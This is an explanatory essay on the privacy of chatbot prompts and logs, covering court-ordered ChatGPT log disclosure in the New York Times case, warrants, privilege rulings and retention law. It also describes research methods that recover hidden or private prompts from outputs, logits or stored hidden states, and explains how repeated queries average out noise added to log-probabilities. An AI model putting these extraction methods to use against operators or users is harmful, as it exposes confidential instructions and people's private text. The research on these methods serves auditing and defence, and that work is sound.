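A complete log can show what somebody typed, which an inferred prompt rarely can. It usually also includes a lot that is unrelated to the investigation. If a chatbot wrote the fraudulent bank email, the same account may contain questions about an illness, a divorce or a tax debt.

People other than the account holder are also at risk. Users paste in messages from relatives, complaints about colleagues and notes on patients, and the people named in them rarely know. Exposure can also harm operators with confidential instructions and artists who sell their prompts or prefer to keep them private. Mallick and colleagues warn that reconstructing the prompt from a picture can expose the artist's "creative recipe", and report that their method withstands reasonable defences.

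### Inferred prompts and stored prompts

Someone can learn a private prompt by inferring it from the model's output or by obtaining the stored copy. On current evidence, the stored copy is a much larger risk for ordinary users.

Even with a model's weights and full logits, SODA found less than 1% of the private tokens in its test and never a whole message. Skapars and colleagues conclude that only an attacker with a large enough collection of outputs could threaten users' privacy. A log, however, contains every word, so anyone who has it doesn't need to reconstruct the conversation. One lawsuit in New York has led to orders for more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations.

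Stored prompts can also reach outsiders without a court order. In 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok because its share button put them on public web pages. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

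The balance is different for operators, because outsiders can often infer the substance of a system prompt without access to logs. Stored hidden states are another exception, since SipIt recovered short prompts from them exactly.

The false details that reconstructions sometimes add can also harm the person blamed for them. EU data-protection law offers that person some help. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are personal data about the candidate. By the same reasoning, a prompt that an investigator attributes to a named person is that person's personal data, so they can ask to see it and have errors corrected.

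### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train models and for reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. Other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it repeats their work, which led to three main orders from Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case:

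| Date | Order to OpenAI | Conversations | Protection for users | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Keep logs that it would otherwise delete | No fixed number | Separate storage | The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 |
| 7 November 2025 | Produce a sample | 20 million | De-identification and a protective order | Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026 |
| 9 March 2026 | Produce two older collections | 78 million and 10 million | De-identification under a protocol to be agreed | OpenAI said in May that the larger one had been open to inspection since April 2025 |

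The first order covered conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but Judge Stein kept the order in place in June 2025, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers. The sample therefore exposed consumers far more than operators who build their own products on OpenAI's models.

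OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed over whether the publishers should get the whole sample of 20 million conversations or only the relevant part. In its brief to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the sample, bear on their works. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also occur in an article. For the rest, it proposed using classifiers to sort conversations by subject, so that nobody on the publishers' side had to read them.

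Judge Wang saw the rest of the logs as relevant too, because OpenAI's defence that training on the articles was fair use depends partly on how people use ChatGPT for other things. OpenAI replied that statistics would be enough to show that use. Judge Stein nonetheless upheld the order in full, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Judge Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He was applying a test for reviewing a colleague's decision, so he did not have to agree that handing over everything was the best solution.

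According to the National Law Review, Judge Stein relied on three privacy protections: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order limiting what the parties can do with the material. OpenAI had cited an earlier case in which an appeal court stopped the wholesale disclosure of wiretapped telephone calls. Judge Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure.

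The comparison with wiretaps is fair to the users who typed the messages, but it leaves out the colleagues, patients and relatives mentioned in them, who didn't volunteer any information. Neither they nor the users had a practical way to object.

### What de-identification leaves behind

OpenAI's software removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers from the sample. OpenAI told the court that the software was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone directly, such as medical details, confidential source code or a trading strategy. Such details can still identify a person when combined. The brief cites a 2006 case in which AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

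Removing more text can also make the logs less useful. OpenAI delivered the first version of the sample on 15 December 2025. According to the publishers' sanctions motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), it contained more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, because OpenAI had added extra layers to an AI redaction tool. Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say it was still missing many of their own names and web addresses, which they needed to search for.

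OpenAI also limited access. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. These controls may protect users better than another round of redaction, because they leave the text readable for analysis but make it harder to spread.

The same court treated the Times's own use of AI differently. OpenAI asked for the logs of that use, but Judge Wang refused the request, as Susskind (2026) explains in *Discoverability of AI Data*. She found the logs irrelevant to the central issue and the burden of producing them disproportionate. The Times would have had to check more than 80,000 entries for privileged material, which she estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million.

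That is about a minute per entry. At that pace, checking 20 million conversations would take more than 300,000 hours, so in practice nobody can check them all. They could easily include a user's draft letter to a lawyer. The court had a legal basis for treating the two sets of logs differently, since it considered only one set relevant, but people outside the lawsuit end up with less protection than one of the parties.

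### The dispute over missing and searchable logs

The third order concerned logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers hoped these logs would show more copying. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the order, which required both sides to agree on a way to de-identify the logs and protect users.

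In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample as a result. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 conversations because of what it called a processing error. The publishers also allege that OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs, although it had built tools to search conversations for their content and had assembled the 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023.

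These are one side's claims, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind them. OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce the sample, and it told the court that the older collections were incomplete and unrepresentative. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the parties in the main case were also still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

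If the allegations are right, users may have lost privacy unnecessarily. A working search in 2024 might have found the relevant conversations and left the others alone. The publishers wanted all the conversations in large part because they distrusted OpenAI's searches.

### Warrants and privilege

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US case in which investigators used a search warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify a suspected administrator of child-abuse websites. While chatting with an undercover agent, the suspect had mentioned using ChatGPT and had shared some harmless exchanges, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*.

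Investigators used the warrant to request data from OpenAI on the account behind those exchanges, including the user's name, payment details and other conversations. OpenAI supplied some data, though the agents had identified their suspect from other clues. The investigators already had the prompts and wanted to find the person who wrote them, which reverses the usual task of recovering a prompt. An unusual prompt can identify a user almost as a fingerprint would, even if its content is innocent. The request was narrower than the publishers' because it concerned a single user, but broader because it included conversations unrelated to the ones that identified that user.

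When investigators obtain a user's chats, the user may argue that they are privileged. Two American federal courts reached different results in February 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a man facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could use the documents because Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose conversations to the authorities, and no lawyer had told the man to do the work.

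In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the AI materials of a woman who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. The protection was mainly for work product, which is material someone prepares for a lawsuit. A person usually loses this protection by revealing the material to an opponent, and the judge did not consider typing into ChatGPT to be such a disclosure.

The two decisions can be reconciled. Attorney-client privilege requires a confidential exchange with a lawyer, which a consumer chatbot doesn't provide. Work-product protection depends more on who prepared the material and for whom, and a person without a lawyer has to prepare their own case. A user who has a lawyer but asks a chatbot for legal help on their own initiative has the weakest claim to protection. Neither decision binds other courts.

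### Duties to keep logs and duties to delete them

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

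The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. A log could meet this requirement without containing every prompt, and most general conversations with a chatbot fall outside the high-risk category. An investigator with the bank email therefore can't rely on the Act's logging rules for a record of the request behind it.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a number for the content. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the provider may supply it, but must explain the user's responsibilities and, for at least six months, keep a log of who received it. This log can help trace a picture or text to its recipient, but it need not include the prompt.

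The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose for holding the data requires, and people can often demand deletion. The regulation sets no single period for chatbot logs. A provider might justify keeping a conversation for a year if it was flagged for fraud, but it would be harder to justify keeping everyone's conversations that long in case one is needed later.

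The GDPR's right to deletion has an exception for data needed for legal claims. But a legal obligation under the GDPR has to come from EU or national law, so an American court order does not create one by itself. A provider holding European users' chats for an American lawsuit needs another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the users' interests. This ground is easier to defend for a small set of relevant chats than for all of them.

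### Whether hidden states are personal data

A provider that deletes a chat may still have traces of it in a cache or in stored representations of a document. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it takes account of the means somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Stored numbers can therefore be personal data even if a human can't read them.

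Regulators have so far argued mostly about a model's weights. Hamburg's data protection commissioner said in 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said more cautiously that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. It said regulators have to assess this case by case.

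Neither position settles the status of hidden states. In reply to the Hamburg position, Nikolaou and colleagues distinguish weights, which result from training on an enormous amount of text, from hidden states, which come from one particular prompt. They argue that a system that stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's text, because that text can be recovered from them.

Their argument is strong for a provider that holds both the hidden states and the weights. Such a provider has a practical way to recover any personal data in the prompt, at least when it has stored the states for every position. The argument is weaker when the provider has only the last hidden state or heavily compressed states.

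Whether cached model states count as personal data may also depend on who holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can link it to people, but not for a recipient with no realistic means of doing so. Someone who obtained a cache without the right weights might be such a recipient, since Luo and colleagues recovered almost nothing with weights from the wrong model. But anyone can get the weights of an open model, so a company storing states from Llama or Qwen could hardly rely on this argument.

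The cautious course is to treat hidden states like the text that produced them. This would require little change for short-lived caches, because they expire within hours. It matters more for systems that store representations of documents for months, where a request to delete a document should also cover its representations.

### What the safeguards cost oversight

Skapars and colleagues advise providers to restrict access to logits, avoid exposing weights where possible, and cover the storage and transmission of logits in their agreements with users. Nazir and colleagues, by contrast, argue that "prompts should not be considered secrets" because tools for inspecting hidden prompts help keep providers accountable.

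The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because they are mostly worried about different prompts. Customers already know what they typed, so withholding log-probabilities from them mainly protects hidden instructions, which Nazir and colleagues want to inspect. Users are at risk when somebody stores or shares the log-probabilities from their conversations, and the advice about storage directly addresses that risk.

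A provider could restrict stored logits and still give auditors log-probabilities from a live product. This would make operators' system prompts somewhat less secret. But operators can't count on much secrecy anyway, so they shouldn't put passwords or customers' details in a system prompt. As with confidential audits of system prompts, someone would have to decide who qualifies as an auditor, and a provider that made this decision alone could exclude its critics.

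Keeping weights private would cost oversight more, since researchers could then test a candidate prompt thoroughly only with the provider's help.

Adding noise to log-probabilities is a possible compromise, but someone can average out the noise by repeating a query. Suppose a hidden instruction changes a token's log-probability by 0.01 and the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One query is too noisy to reveal the change, but averaging 10,000 queries reduces the standard deviation to 0.001, which makes the change obvious. The provider can prevent this by adding the same noise every time someone repeats a query, or by limiting queries. Both measures would also hide small effects from an honest auditor, who may be looking for such slight shifts in a chatbot's preferences.

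Deleting logs sooner protects users against leaks, warrants and lawsuits, because nobody can disclose a log that no longer exists. But it also removes the best evidence. A fraud victim may not complain for months, and an innocent person may need the log to prove that they asked for a training exercise. Krishna and colleagues' search for AI-written text would also fail without the logs. One compromise is to delete most conversations quickly and keep those that someone has reported or that a court has specifically ordered the provider to save.

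Targeted searches preserve more of the evidence while exposing fewer people. But someone has to choose the search terms and run the searches honestly. N-gram matching finds copied sentences but misses paraphrases, and a provider has little incentive to look hard for evidence against itself. An independent examiner could run the search inside the provider's systems, using terms proposed by both sides, and test it by checking whether it finds planted examples. This would have suited the New York dispute, where the publishers needed perhaps a thousand conversations but didn't trust OpenAI to find them.

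Requiring a court order makes a judge consider the request before anyone sees a log. But the process is slow, and the Times waited almost two years from its complaint to the first delivery of the sample. The requirement also leaves out journalists and researchers who have no lawsuit. A judge's approval doesn't guarantee a narrow request, as the New York case shows, so court orders work best when combined with a targeted search.

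### When a reconstruction is proportionate

An investigator should start with a specific, answerable question. For example, it is reasonable to ask a provider whether anyone asked its chatbot for a locked-account notice in the bank's name during the week before the email. A request for everything the suspected sender has ever typed is much harder to justify, because it treats even unrelated parts of their life as potential evidence.

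Investigators should start with the least intrusive sources. For the bank email, these are the message itself, any original files, and whatever the victim or sender will share. Inferring a candidate prompt from the email exposes no stored conversations, so it can reasonably come next, as long as the investigator treats the result as a lead. If the question is still open and serious enough, the provider can search its logs for the email's text and produce the matching exchange. Investigators should turn to the rest of the account last, and only if that exchange raises a question that can't be resolved without it. Judge Stein's ruling suggests that an American court may not require this order, so investigators and the people they ask for data will often have to choose it themselves.

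Few people need to see what an investigator finds. The investigator can remove the names of bystanders, show the full conversation only to those who have to judge it, and delete the copies when the case ends. A reconstructed prompt needs to be clearly labeled as an inference wherever it appears, because a colleague who finds it in a file may otherwise mistake it for a quotation.

The person accused of writing the prompt should have a chance to reply before anyone acts on the result. They may have an earlier draft, or evidence that someone else was using the account. If they might destroy evidence, the provider can preserve the relevant log before the investigator tells them. They need to see the candidate prompt, the rival explanations and the evidence for each, because they can't answer an accusation based on inferred words without knowing what those words are.
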